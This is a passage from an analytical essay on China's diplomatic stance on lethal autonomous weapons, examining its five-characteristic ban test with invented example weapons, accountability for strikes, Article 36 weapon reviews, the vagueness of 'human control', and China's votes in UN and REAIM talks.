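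A better argument for the open reading comes from China's description of acceptable weapons. They may have "a high degree of autonomy", but they are "always under human control", people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. On the cumulative reading, a weapon that is not indiscriminate but that nobody can suspend fits neither of the two categories China proposed. It is not unacceptable, because it lacks one of the five characteristics, and it is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. So either a weapon can be unacceptable without having all five characteristics, or the power to suspend it is not really a condition of being acceptable.

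### Four invented weapons

The difference between the readings is easier to see with examples. None of these four weapons is a real system.

- **Air-defence gun.** A warship's gun detects and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. A sailor watches the screen and can stop it.
- **Loitering munition.** This is a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. It searches for tanks for two hours, chooses one and attacks without asking, but its operator can recall it.
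- **Swarm.** Forty armed drones hunt for artillery while an operator supervises them. Enemy jamming cuts the link halfway through, and their software makes them carry on.
- **Underwater drone.** It hunts warships for months without receiving any signals. It revises its own profile of what a warship sounds like, and develops tactics that its designers did not foresee.

| | Air-defence gun | Loitering munition | Swarm after losing its link | Underwater drone |
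|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task? | No | No, since the operator keeps control | No, since the operator supervised the first half | Yes, unless setting the original profile counts |
| Impossible to terminate? | No | No | Not at launch, but yes after the jamming | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target? | No | No | No | No, it still looks for warships |
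| Evolves beyond expectations? | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Cumulative reading** | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| **Open reading** | Outside the ban | Probably outside | Arguably inside | Probably inside |
| **Meets China's standard for "acceptable"?** | Yes, if it complies with the law | Yes, if it complies with the law | No, nobody can suspend it | No, nobody can suspend it |

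On the cumulative reading, which bans only weapons with all five characteristics, all four weapons are outside the ban. The underwater drone comes closest, with four of the five. It falls outside the ban because it can still tell a warship from a ferry, and it would be banned only if its designers removed that ability.

The swarm matters most in practice, because armed forces routinely jam each other's drones. Its designers must decide in advance whether the drones return, land, destroy themselves or continue the attack when the link fails. China's standard for acceptable weapons seems to rule out continuing, because it requires that a person be able to suspend the weapon "at any time". If Beijing imposed that rule on its own forces, it would be demanding, more so than many critics of the five-part test acknowledge.

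But China did not propose to make that standard binding. It wrote that countries should "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" for acceptable weapons, taking account of battlefield conditions and their national situation. China therefore left the paper's demanding requirements to each government, and the part that might become a treaty covers very little.

The loitering munition easily meets China's standard, even though its operator may never look at the tank before the munition hits it. If she doesn't, she has control of the weapon but has exercised no judgment about that particular target. The standard does not distinguish her from an operator who watches the video and recalls the munition when a bus appears.

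### What a ban would add to existing law

International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. On the cumulative reading, every weapon in China's unacceptable class kills regardless of its target, so no army could lawfully use one today. The other four characteristics only reduce the number of indiscriminate weapons the new ban would cover.

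The GGE's draft similarly overlaps with existing law. It prohibits the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) told the GGE that this provision "reflects and operationalizes" the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Unpredictable effects are enough for a prohibition under the draft, whereas China's proposal would ban the same weapon only if it were also impossible to stop, free of all human intervention and capable of evolving.

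A treaty that repeats existing law can still be useful. It could forbid sales of a weapon as well as its use, as the laser protocol does. It could also settle in advance that a whole type of weapon is unlawful, so that lawyers don't have to argue over each attack. But China's proposal would achieve less than the laser protocol did, because governments had disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, while none argues that it may release a machine that kills everyone it encounters.

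### The dispute over an empty class

Critics conclude that China has offered to ban weapons that hardly anyone would build. Kania wrote in 2018 that such a ban could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising semi-autonomous weapons, and even fully autonomous ones that lack some of the characteristics China lists. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that because a weapon must have all of these characteristics to be banned, the ban would leave out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. He adds that these weapons may still fail to tell civilians from soldiers in cluttered surroundings. Qiao-Franco and Bode likewise find that China supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of LAWS.

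The class will probably stay small, because a commander wants a weapon that hits what he intends and stops when he orders it to. A weapon with all five characteristics could attack his own troops, and he would be unable to stop it. The PLA has as much reason to avoid such a weapon as any other force, so China would give up little by banning it.

The PLA has used a much broader definition for its own purposes. Kania cites its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The loitering munition, the swarm and the underwater drone would all qualify. The dictionary shows that Chinese officers had a workable description of the weapons that the five-part test leaves out, though the two definitions need not match, since the dictionary was not written as a treaty proposal.

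Chinese delegates to the GGE disagree that their definition is narrow. They told academic researchers in interviews that technology was progressing quickly and could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, no weapon meets the definition yet, but some soon could, and states should ban them before anyone deploys them. The laser protocol is a fair precedent, as governments adopted it before blinding lasers were in wide use.

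The delegates defended only one characteristic, or two if "no oversight" also means that nobody can stop the weapon. That part of their reply is plausible, because a weapon without human oversight is no longer hard to imagine, and the underwater drone has none. But they did not explain, at least in the published account, why a weapon without oversight must also be indiscriminate and evolve before states may ban it. If the absence of oversight is the danger, states could ban weapons for that reason alone, and the ban would cover the underwater drone.

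The interviews are still useful evidence about motive. They suggest that some Chinese diplomats regard the test as a precaution against American weapons, not simply a way to protect Chinese ones. It could be both, since a test that might one day constrain an American programme and leaves Chinese programmes alone in the meantime would suit Beijing well.

China has not publicly withdrawn the test. In its November 2025 CCW paper, China does not repeat the five characteristics or name the 2022 paper, but it introduces the papers it does name with "such as", so the list was not meant to be complete. Mako reports that China kept the cumulative threshold unchanged in its contributions through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

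### Who answers for an "acceptable" weapon?

Suppose the loitering munition mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the family on it. The weapon was under human control in China's sense, because the operator could have recalled it. She did not recall it because she was supervising three other drones and saw nothing wrong.

China's 2022 paper requires the people who develop and use acceptable weapons to receive training and observe the relevant laws, but it does not assign responsibility for deaths in a particular strike. It also includes compliance with the law in its definition of "acceptable". A government could therefore respond to an unlawful killing by deciding that the weapon had not been acceptable, without holding anyone responsible.

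For weapons China would not ban, responsibility depends on its 2021 phrase "human as the final subject of responsibility." That "human" could be any of at least three parties, with very different consequences.

**The operator** is the last person who could have prevented the deaths, so she is the obvious candidate if "final" means last in time. But she did not choose the tractor, and the gravest breaches of Additional Protocol I require wilful conduct. A prosecutor might have a case if she had ignored a warning on her screen. Otherwise, punishing her would mostly mean blaming her for a design and workload she did not choose.

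**The commander** decided to send the munition over farmland. He may be criminally responsible if he knew at the time that it often mistook tractors for tanks. The treaty also makes superiors answerable when they fail to prevent or punish breaches by their subordinates, but that rule is hard to apply here because a drone cannot commit a crime and the operator may not have committed one. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was at fault.

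**The state** is the easiest party to hold responsible in law. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to find a guilty individual first. Still, the family would have to persuade some authority that the attack broke the law, and an honest mistake by soldiers who took every feasible precaution may not be a violation. Families also seldom have a court where they can bring such a claim against a foreign government.

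The Chinese wording refers to humankind and doesn't specify whether the state or the commander is responsible. If China means the state, the phrase restates a duty it already has. If it means the commander, the phrase could require real changes, such as a record of who authorised each launch and what that person knew about the weapon's errors.

Lawyers use the term "accountability gap" for cases where a weapon kills people unlawfully but no individual had the knowledge or intent that a criminal conviction requires. Mako argues that the gap widens when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous, with what China calls "appropriate" human involvement, because everyone who influenced the strike can blame someone else.

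The accountability gap partly predates autonomous weapons. Ordinary missiles also malfunction and kill civilians, and often nobody goes to prison. A court can hold someone accountable for launching an autonomous weapon if he knew, or had the information to know, how it was likely to behave. When an armed force tests a weapon more thoroughly and tells commanders the results, fewer of them can plead ignorance.

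Other participants in the Geneva talks have been more specific about where responsibility lies. France's delegate said in March 2026 that the chain of command would remain responsible for violations. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign Stop Killer Robots on the GGE's draft, reports that the draft refers to a "chain of human command and control". Holding the chain of command responsible still does not identify the guilty person in the tractor case, but it directs an investigator to the officers who planned and ordered the attack.

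An investigator also needs evidence. The ICRC notes that the GGE's draft requires LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If the munition had recorded what its sensors detected and why its software classed the tractor as a tank, an investigator could begin to separate a design fault from a careless launch. A weapon could meet China's 2022 standard for acceptable weapons, "secure, credible, reliable and manageable", without keeping any such record.

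### Reviews before a weapon enters service

Much therefore depends on what an armed force learns about a weapon before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) describes this as one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. According to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a state must review a weapon before deploying it to its forces.

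For the loitering munition, a serious review would examine how often the software mistakes tractors and buses for tanks in terrain where the PLA expects to use it. Reviewers might approve it for open desert and forbid it near villages. For the swarm, they would need to know what the drones do after they lose their link and how far they can travel before the information behind the attack is out of date.

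The underwater drone is harder to review because it changes its own target profile after launch, and a state must also review modifications to existing weapons. Reviewers could approve the drone as it left the factory, but a month later it would be using a profile that no lawyer had reviewed. They would probably have to reject it or require its designers to lock the profile before launch. An honest Article 36 review could therefore stop a weapon that China's proposed ban would miss.

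Mako found that China's mechanisms for these reviews remain opaque to outsiders. China ratified Additional Protocol I in 1983, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), also by Mako, and Article 70 of its National Defense Law affirms the duty to observe treaties. But China does not publish detailed review procedures comparable to those of many Western states. It is unclear who conducts the reviews, at what stage of development, and whether the reviewers can stop a programme.

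China may still carry out reviews despite this secrecy. The ICRC notes that only a limited number of states are known to have set up review mechanisms, and Mako concedes that other major powers also disclose little about the autonomous weapons they are building. But there is some reason to doubt the quality of Chinese reviews. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese defence experts worried that the PLA's standards, testing and evaluation were not robust enough. Lawyers who review AI weapons rely on test results, so poor testing weakens their reviews.

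In 2016, China called national weapons reviews insufficient for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its 2022 paper nevertheless leaves the weapons it classes as acceptable to national measures, and these are the weapons that armed forces are most likely to buy.

Other governments have one modest way to find out more. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, Article 36 implies a duty to set up internal review procedures, and other parties can ask to be informed about them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but most of its allies have. They could ask Beijing which office reviews autonomous weapons, whether a software update triggers a new review, and whether commanders receive the error rates before launch. Beijing could answer these questions without revealing any weapon's design.

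## Why the wording stays vague

Since 2021, China's diplomats have repeated, with small changes, that relevant weapon systems must be under human control. They could write a precise rule if they wanted one, such as requiring an officer of a certain rank to approve every attack on people and to have seen the target within the past few minutes.

### How a vague promise works

That sentence has four blanks. Beijing does not specify which human has control, over what, when, or how much. Readers fill the blanks to suit themselves:

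| Left open | A campaigner's reading | A military planner's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which human? | The operator | Anyone involved, including a programmer |
| Control of what? | Each attack | The mission as a whole |
| When? | Just before the strike | While officers plan the mission |
| How much? | Enough time and information to refuse | A working off switch |

A campaigner against killer robots and a military planner can both welcome the vague wording. The campaigner counts China among the governments that want to restrain these weapons, and Beijing gets credit for that in Geneva. The planner doesn't have to give up any weapon, because every project he has in mind is allowed under his own reading of the wording.

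Because the wording is vague, nobody can later show that China broke its promise of human control. If a Chinese drone killed a family and no one had looked at the target, a critic could object that no human was in control. China could answer that a commander had set the search area, and the wording would support either claim.

The facts may also be hard to verify. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) recounts a dispute over Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts suggested that the munitions had hunted retreating fighters without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive maintained that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. Outsiders could not easily verify which account was right.

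The Geneva Centre for Security Policy warned in its *General Statement* (2024) to the UN talks that states may resort to "nominal human control" unless they specify what control requires. The centre added that people defer more to a machine's suggestions as the machine becomes more autonomous. An armed force could therefore keep the same approval procedure for years while the people giving approval exercised less and less judgment.

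### What vagueness costs

China tends to get less credit for the promise over time, because experts learn to discount it. After reviewing Chinese government and PLA publications on the subject in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) expected the PLA to add fully autonomous weapons to its arsenal once it could control them to its satisfaction, "in spite of public declarations to the contrary". Foreign military planners have even more reason to assume that China interprets the promise loosely, since a mistake would put their own soldiers at risk. If they do, they will probably want similar weapons themselves.

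Bode and colleagues argue that China worries about autonomous weapons mainly because a more advanced rival could use them against it, and that a ban might help restrain such rivals. But a Chinese promise that nobody can check gives Washington no reason to hold back, and Beijing would struggle to trade it for an American one.

According to Benson's *Constructing International Security*, people have blamed vague security commitments for many wars, most famously the First World War. Before it began, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia firmer guarantees. The comparison with China is loose, since Grey was vague about whether Britain would fight and China is vague about how its weapons work. But in both cases other governments have to guess, and they may well prepare for the worst.

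### Strategic and constructive ambiguity

A state uses strategic ambiguity when it keeps its own position vague to keep its options open. Constructive ambiguity is vagueness that lets parties who disagree accept the same text. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone else had to agree to the wording. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* makes much the same distinction and recommends that governments practise ambiguity together with their counterparts rather than alone.

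American policy on Taiwan is the standard example of strategic ambiguity. An analysis in War on the Rocks explains that Washington wants to deter China from attacking the island without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence, and that binding commitments would make it harder to do both. The uncertainty restrains both sides because each has to allow for the American response it would like least. China's vague wording on human control does not restrain anyone in this way.

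Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gives the best-documented examples of constructive ambiguity. In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, threatening Iraq with "serious consequences" if it kept violating its disarmament obligations. When the United States and Britain invaded four months later, they claimed the resolution authorised the war, which France and Russia denied. No court had jurisdiction to settle the dispute. Byers concludes that the Council's members had knowingly agreed to language that could support either side. French officials reportedly advised Washington to rely on its own interpretation.

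Resolution 242, which followed the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, is vague in a different way. The French version demands that Israel withdraw from "the occupied territories", while the English demands withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which could arguably mean only some of them. Some delegates would accept only one of the two versions. China's position papers also differ between Chinese and English, but China didn't need other governments to agree to them, so those differences more likely come from a translator's choice.

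The vagueness in China's own papers therefore can't be constructive ambiguity between governments. If officials kept the papers vague on purpose, they were using strategic ambiguity. Constructive ambiguity can appear in texts that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiate together. In November 2026 the parties agreed to keep working on rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Governments that want a treaty and those that oppose one could both accept that outcome.

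Ambiguous wording can still favour one side later. Byers points to a World Trade Organization agreement that allows members to refuse patents on plants but requires them to protect plant varieties. Because the agreement exists to strengthen intellectual property, its purpose helps those who want more protection. Something similar could happen with human control. Chinese diplomats have repeated the phrase for years in talks under a humanitarian treaty, and they would now find it awkward to argue that some weapons need no human control.

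### Deliberate hedging

One explanation is that Chinese leaders keep the wording vague because they want both autonomous weapons and praise for restraint. Kania argued this in 2018, describing China's position as one of strategic ambiguity and an "apparent preference for optionality". In her view, Beijing could sound committed to a ban while keeping the flexibility to develop the weapons. She saw a precedent in cyberspace, where China repeatedly denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while building its own offensive forces.

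Kania also suggested that the promise could itself be a weapon. The PLA's concept of legal warfare includes delegitimising an adversary and using law to restrict its actions. A campaign against killer robots might put more pressure on the United States than on China, because public opinion matters more to the American armed forces. Beijing has since used the language that way. In March 2026 its defence ministry's spokesman warned that American military AI could lead to a dystopia like the one in *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026).

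Gerald Mako reached a similar conclusion eight years later, in an article for the Lieber Institute. He calls China's stance comfortable and almost free of risk. The stance allows weapons that people supervise without approving each target. Outsiders can hardly verify compliance, because states mostly assess themselves. He sees no outside pressure strong enough to make Beijing accept stricter rules.

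Kania and Mako infer the motive mostly from who benefits. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) supports them with evidence from official, military and academic sources in China's domestic debate. It finds that one of the debate's three defining principles is the strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security.

A government can benefit from vagueness it did not plan. Kania wrote only that China "might be" strategically ambiguous. Mako concedes that other major powers also protect their flexibility.

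### Ordinary consensus drafting

China's wording may be vague because diplomats write about this subject that way. Kania (2020) noted in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that armed forces worldwide were pursuing such weapons and that definitions of autonomy varied. Diplomats who want over a hundred governments to accept a sentence have little reason to specify ranks, minutes or percentages in it.

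The best evidence comes from an online meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on May 28, 2025, which Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, recorded for Reaching Critical Will. Delegates discussed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", then in the GGE's draft. Many supported it, but they disagreed about when a person must act:

- Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target.
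- France wanted control during development and programming, and when officers set limits on the mission's time, area and objectives.
- Austria wanted control during both development and engagement, though not always of the same kind.
- Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, wanted it at the time of the attack.

The United States opposed the phrase because states interpret such terms differently, and asked for specific measures instead. Russia also opposed it, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. But Bode and colleagues note that the United States calls its own wording, "appropriate" human judgment, "a flexible term". South Korea suggested a footnote or a one-page explanation.

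Some of this vagueness is sensible. Ireland's delegate pointed out that a weapon on the open sea, with few civilians nearby, may need less direct control than one in a city. A single rule for a ship's defensive gun and an urban drone swarm would be too strict for the gun or too loose for the swarm. Brazil called the term "context-appropriate" an elegant way to allow for such differences.

The process also tends to remove details. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) complained that negotiators had deleted a requirement that the weapons' effects be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for their use. The agreement that remains is general. According to the South China Morning Post, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute said in mid-2026 that countries broadly agreed on keeping human control over the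 use of force, but that a global convention was unrealistic.

Consensus drafting explains the shared vocabulary well, which is a good reason not to treat every vague Chinese sentence as a trick. It explains China's own position papers less well, because no other state had to approve them. France was fairly specific in the same talks, and so was China in 2021, when it asked that humans be able to suspend these systems "at any time". Consensus drafting does not explain why China later left that request out of its own reply to the UN.

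### Control by the command and the Party

Alternatively, the wording may seem vague mainly to foreigners. Western campaigners usually take "human control" to mean that an operator decides on a target. Chinese officials may instead mean that weapons, like soldiers, must do what their commanders and the Communist Party intend. On that reading, a missile that picks its own target within limits its commanders set is under control, but a drone whose operator ignores headquarters is not, even though a human decides every shot.

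Metcalf provides the strongest support for this explanation. The PLA belongs to the Party and treats military ethics as a political matter, in which right conduct follows from the Party's guidance. Its main difficulty with autonomous weapons is therefore how to benefit from machines that act by themselves without weakening the Party's absolute control. According to Metcalf, current PLA doctrine does not accept an operator handing a weapon over to AI. Kania likewise doubted that the PLA would release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Its commanders are reluctant to give even people much independence, let alone machines, though they seem fairly comfortable with limiting the human role to supervision.

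Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also list "the primacy of Party-led human control" among the principles of the Chinese debate, but the PLA's newspaper seldom puts it that way. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles by keyword. The number of articles giving human commanders the final decision when forces use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that rise reflects the newspaper's growing interest in AI, since articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled. Arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumbered those about Party control by more than 20 to one.

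The count is better evidence that control belongs to the commander than that it belongs to the Party. Lim warns against separating the two too sharply, because professional responsibility and Party control overlap in the PLA. Metcalf similarly found no discussion of the Party in the PLA texts on AI ethics, and suggested that its role might be implicit. That is plausible, but it makes the idea of Party control hard to test, because a text would then count as support whether or not it mentioned the Party.

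### Divided authorship

China's statements and its weapons may simply be the work of different people. Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. Foreign ministry officials want China to look responsible and avoid isolation, while PLA engineers want drones that still work when the enemy jams their links, so the statements and the weapons can conflict even if nobody is lying.

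Secrecy makes this more likely. The PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, and Metcalf found no published PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. Diplomats may not know what they would be promising, in which case general wording is the safest choice. The vague wording could also be a compromise between ministries, a form of constructive ambiguity in which officials who disagree accept the same words.

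Divided authorship would also explain the abrupt change of April 2018, when Chinese diplomats submitted a paper that did not call for a ban on use, then called for one days later. But the Party has authority over both the diplomats and the soldiers, and its leaders could order them to agree on a precise rule. If the leaders know about the mismatch and leave it alone because it suits them, the vagueness is a form of hedging, even if it began with divided authorship.

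### How practice fills the gap

Even when the official wording is vague, armed forces must decide how much control their operators get. Bode and colleagues argue that these decisions, repeated over years of designing, testing and using weapons, do more than declarations to set the accepted level of human control.

Nobody has to defend these decisions at the UN. Some are technical, such as how broadly to define a target profile. A broader profile means the weapon misses fewer tanks, but it also makes the weapon more likely to hit something that merely resembles one. Others concern the operator, such as how far she should trust the system's output and how many seconds she has to veto an attack.

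Bode and colleagues draw their main evidence from air defence. Successive systems have reduced the operator's part in each decision while making the job more complex. Human-factors research suggests that operators need to understand how the system reaches its results, know the situation well enough, and be able to question the system's output. Bode and colleagues find that air-defence operators do not meet these conditions. Reduced control became normal without any government announcing it as a policy. American delegates in Geneva later cited the Phalanx and Aegis air-defence systems as models of appropriate human-machine interaction.

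The meaning of "human control" could therefore change even if the wording of China's documents does not. If several armed forces, including the PLA, let one operator supervise forty attack drones, diplomats may describe that arrangement as ordinary human control ten years from now. But other governments do not necessarily accept a practice because it is common. Air-defence systems mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, and states might object much more to a machine that targets people.

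### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different expectations about conduct:

| Explanation | Votes and talks | Military writing | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate hedging | China supports general principles but resists precise limits on weapons it wants | Officers treat autonomy as an advantage and law as a tool against rivals | The PLA builds highly autonomous weapons that stay just outside the five-part test |
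| Ordinary drafting | China behaves like other major powers and accepts details when they do | Internal rules may be much more precise than public statements | Chinese weapons resemble those of other major powers |
| Control by command and Party | China supports wording about command and responsibility but resists a duty for operators to approve each strike | Officers place control with commanders or Party bodies and worry about machines acting alone | The PLA buys secure links and remote shutdown, and avoids weapons that headquarters cannot reach |
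| Divided authorship | Diplomats offer more than the PLA has agreed to, and positions shift abruptly | Officers ignore the diplomats' phrases or define the weapons differently | Designers take no account of China's positions in Geneva |

Many of these predictions overlap. More vague statements from Beijing would fit all four explanations, and so would a drone that attacks by itself under supervision. An abstention on a treaty resolution fits hedging and ordinary drafting equally well, and also fits control by the command if the resolution would require an operator's approval for each strike. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that views on the GGE's draft were still sharply divided in March 2026. China's opposition to a particular clause therefore means little unless other major powers accept that clause.

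Some kinds of evidence would better distinguish between these explanations. If China refused a detailed rule that the United States, Russia and France had all accepted, ordinary drafting practice would no longer explain its position. If a PLA manual used the five-part test, that would count against the divided-authorship explanation. If the PLA fielded a weapon that searched for targets for weeks while headquarters could not reach it, it would be hard to argue that China uses "control" to mean control by the command.

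Hedging and divided authorship are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because under either, China's diplomats would promise more restraint than the PLA practises. They differ in whether the leadership knows and approves of this, and outsiders rarely see the documents that would show it. The explanations can also all be true at once. Kania combined hedging, a centralised command culture and possible "daylight" between diplomats and soldiers in a single article.

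Hedging is also the hardest explanation to refute, because a government that wants to keep its options open may sometimes show restraint for that very reason. If China accepted a precise limit that kept the PLA from getting a weapon it wanted, that would be clear evidence against hedging.

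## How China has voted and bargained in the UN talks

How China votes and negotiates is a better test of how much human control it would accept than its position papers, because there it has to respond to wording that others wrote. Since 2023 it has usually neither led the talks nor openly blocked them. Most of the refusals have come from the United States and Russia, so China has seldom had to show its own limits.

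### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice, once in its First Committee and again in plenary. The resolutions are not binding and no country has a veto, so a government gives up little by voting yes. The table shows First Committee votes, except that the 2023 figure comes from the plenary.

| Resolution | Main request | For–against–abstaining | China |
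|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 152 for | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, Nov 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | Not clear from the total |
| Autonomous weapons, Nov 2025 | CCW parties should complete the elements of an instrument | 156–5–8 | Abstained |
| Military AI, Nov 2025 | Three days of talks in Geneva | 163–5–5 | Did not vote against |
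| AI in nuclear command, Nov 2025 | Human control and oversight | 115–8–44 | Did not vote against |
| Autonomous weapons, Oct 2026 | The CCW should "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 | Did not vote against |

China's abstention in November 2025 is the most informative of these votes, because China agreed with much of the text. Austria and 30 co-sponsors had put the resolution forward. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it stressed the role of humans in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability", which is close to China's own formula. It noted the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, a division similar to one China had proposed in 2022. It also left the work with the CCW, the forum China prefers. The campaigners considered the text modest.

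China's most likely objection was to the timing. The sponsors wanted the elements completed "with a view to future negotiation", while China had told the same committee a few weeks earlier that a binding instrument should wait until conditions were mature. China may also have disliked the sponsors' encouragement of "further exchanges". In May 2025, 96 states had attended consultations set up by the previous year's resolution. More such meetings would give states a second forum for the subject, outside the CCW, in which no single state could block a decision.

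Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the delegations that explained their votes. The United States, Iran and Russia had requested separate votes on individual paragraphs. Fifteen states abstained on one paragraph of the preamble and thirteen on one of the operative paragraphs, but only eight abstained on the resolution as a whole. Some governments therefore abstained on a paragraph but still supported the resolution. China could have done the same, but it abstained on the whole resolution, which suggests it had a reservation about the resolution's direction and not just its wording.

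In October 2026 the sponsors asked for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, but does not name the nine states that abstained, so China may have voted yes or abstained. A yes vote would have endorsed negotiations that China considered premature a year earlier, while an abstention would have meant that its position had not visibly changed, even though the GGE had agreed on a definition in the meantime.

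China has been more comfortable with resolutions on military AI in general. Its reply of April 2025 was to the first of these, from 2024. The second set up the informal exchanges of June 2026, where China's disarmament ambassador spoke. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the second, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection that the text risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". (Klare counts 166 votes in favour; Reaching Critical Will counts 163.) American opposition let China look cooperative while committing to little, since the resolution required only a meeting.

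The nuclear resolution was the most specific about human control. The text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows that the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The plenary adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists France, Russia, Britain and the United States among the eight states that voted against it in committee, which makes China the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not. It also reports that nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained, so China probably abstained. The resolution covered the whole command system, including sensors and communications, and a nuclear power could object to that breadth while keeping the launch decision in human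 hands. This might explain why China did not vote yes, even though it repeatedly calls for human control of weapons.

### The REAIM summits

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, take place outside the UN. Each government chooses whether to endorse the closing document.

| Summit | Closing document | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A short "call to action" on responsible use, including human responsibility for decisions | Endorsed |
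| Seoul, September 2024 | A longer "blueprint for action", which about 60 countries endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Some 20 principles, which 35 of 85 countries endorsed | Did not endorse |

China endorsed the vaguest of the three documents and stayed out of the more detailed ones. In Seoul it did not endorse the blueprint, which included human judgment and control over the use of force and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, China's main rival, accepted this slightly more precise text. That is some evidence against the idea that China's wording is vague only because all diplomats write vaguely.

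But the evidence is weaker than it looks. None of the documents was binding, and even the blueprint left each government to decide what human involvement was "appropriate". China may also have objected to the forum more than to the text. Both founding hosts are American allies, and Beijing regularly argues that the UN should set the rules for AI. By 2026 the United States had also stopped endorsing the documents, so the third refusal does not set China apart.

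### "Judgment" and "control" in the Geneva draft

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between meetings. When delegates met online on May 28, 2025, the updated draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The chair asked them whether people must always directly control a weapon while it selects and engages a target, or could sometimes exercise control earlier and more indirectly.

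Most of the delegations that spoke about the phrase supported it. Austria and Belgium would have preferred to add "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. The dispute Varella recorded was over the whole phrase, not one of its two words. The Americans objected in particular to combining the terms "in a single package". They accepted that controlling a weapon is one way to comply with the law, but denied that the law requires it. Australia agreed with them on the law but supported the phrase as a compromise. Britain similarly held that the law does not explicitly require human control, but that nobody can comply without it.

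Delegates also explained what they took the two words to mean:

- For South Africa, control meant directly operating the weapon and engaging the target. Judgment was the higher decision about when, how and under what conditions to use it.
- Australia counted design, testing and the setting of parameters as control, and commanders' decisions to use a weapon in an operation as judgment.
- Britain described judgment as the ability to decide where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening during its life cycle and limiting its effects.
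- Germany thought that control already includes an element of judgment.

South Africa and Australia mean very different things by "control". For Australia, an engineer who tests a drone's software exercises control, even though she has no part in any attack. South Africa's meaning requires someone to oversee the drone throughout the targeting process.

Varella does not name China on either side of the argument about the phrase. According to other sources, China has used "control" for years. It rejected "human judgement" as vague in 2016 and has not adopted it in its main papers since. China would lose its preferred word if negotiators kept only "judgment", which is closer to American usage. But it has never said whether it means "control" in the South African or the Australian sense.

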